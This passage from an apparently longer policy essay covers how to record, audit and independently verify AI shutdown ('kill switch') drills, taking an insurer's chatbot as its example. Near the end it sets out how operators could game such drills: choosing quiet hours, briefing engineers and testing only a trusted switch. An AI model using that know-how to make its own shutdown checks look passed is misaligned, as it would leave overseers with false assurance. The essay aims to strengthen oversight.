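The insurer should not keep every record for ever. Under DORA's technical standard, firms must store evidence of incidents securely and for no longer than its purpose requires. RTS 6 requires high-frequency traders to keep order records for a fixed five years. The drill record contains no customer's words, so the insurer can keep it for many years. Customers' chats may include medical details or bank numbers, so the insurer should delete them much sooner unless they belong to an incident.

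### Who should check?

The insurer's own signature on the test record costs the least and gives the weakest assurance. Internal audit gives stronger assurance, particularly if it watched the drill. A hired outside auditor brings an outside perspective but has a financial interest in being hired again.

That problem already worries people who test the most advanced models. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters. This pressure can affect a test even when everyone is honest. An auditor might test the switch the lab suggests, at a time that suits the lab, and accurately report that it worked.

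California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies choose their own. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any without enough independence or technical skill. UA.News reports that auditors would also have to give regulators unredacted findings, so a company could not soften them first.

The panel's suggestions on whistleblowers may matter just as much for drills. It wants to extend existing protections to contractors and former employees, and someone who knows that the insurer discarded the results of three failed drills may well be a contractor who has since left.

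Governor Newsom's September order asked experts to consider going further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists, among the proposed changes, an independent verifier inside each frontier lab and a kill switch whose effectiveness such a verifier confirms "on an ongoing basis". Ongoing checks suit systems that change every week. But a verifier who shares an office with the engineers for a year may start to adopt their views, so the state would need to rotate verifiers.

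If the state assigns auditors, labs can't choose their own, but the state needs enough competent auditors to assign. SB 813 is partly an attempt to create them. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes a new commission that writes minimum and more advanced procedures for assessing AI systems, and can suspend or end an auditor's registration. But if only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, the state would keep assigning the same auditors to the same few labs.

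For staged attacks, DORA lets a firm use its own testers if the authority agrees, but requires outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders. A similar arrangement would suit the insurer. Internal audit could observe most drills, and once a year an outside auditor could choose the night and hour of the drill and which switch to test. This would take the auditor perhaps a day and would prevent the insurer from preparing for a known date.

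### How much evidence is too much?

Producing evidence takes time. PolicyRisk reports the SEC's estimate that each of 500 brokers spends 160 hours a year complying with the market-access rule. With outside hardware and software, that comes to about $92,000 per firm, or $46 million for the whole industry. Knight Capital's $460 million loss equals ten years of those industry-wide costs.

The comparison makes record-keeping look more effective than it is, because Knight was already subject to the rule when it failed. Requiring firms to keep evidence is worthwhile only if it leads them to look for missing controls, which Knight's compliance review had not done.

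Four full drills a year at 40 staff hours each would also take the insurer 160 hours. For a company of ten people with one chatbot, that would be a month of one person's working time. Such a company could reasonably keep a one-page record of what it turned off, when, what the supplier's log showed and what it repaired.

A detailed record also helps attackers. The specimen names the tool that bypassed the gateway, the people who can operate the switch and the weeks when the stop was incomplete. The insurer should keep those details in a restricted annex, which the auditor reads on the premises, and circulate only the results. Similarly, under DORA the authority receives a summary of the findings from a staged attack. The American bill goes further and exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. That would protect the switches but also keep other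 operators from learning which kinds of stop tend to fail. The government could publish the causes of failures without naming the companies.

The most serious objection is that firms will learn how to pass the drills. An operator that expects trouble for every failed drill will choose a quiet hour, brief the engineer beforehand, add handlers and test only the switch it trusts. The record's fields for staffing and omissions make this easier to spot. The regulator's response to a failure probably matters more. If a company finds a fault, repairs it and passes a retest, a regulator should treat that as the control working as intended.

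An unbroken run of passes deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If a suspension path breaks about once every two years, as in the earlier calculations, monthly drills over five years should uncover two or three faults, and the chance of finding none is about 8% (e^−2.5). An auditor who receives 60 perfect records should ask to choose the time of the next drill.
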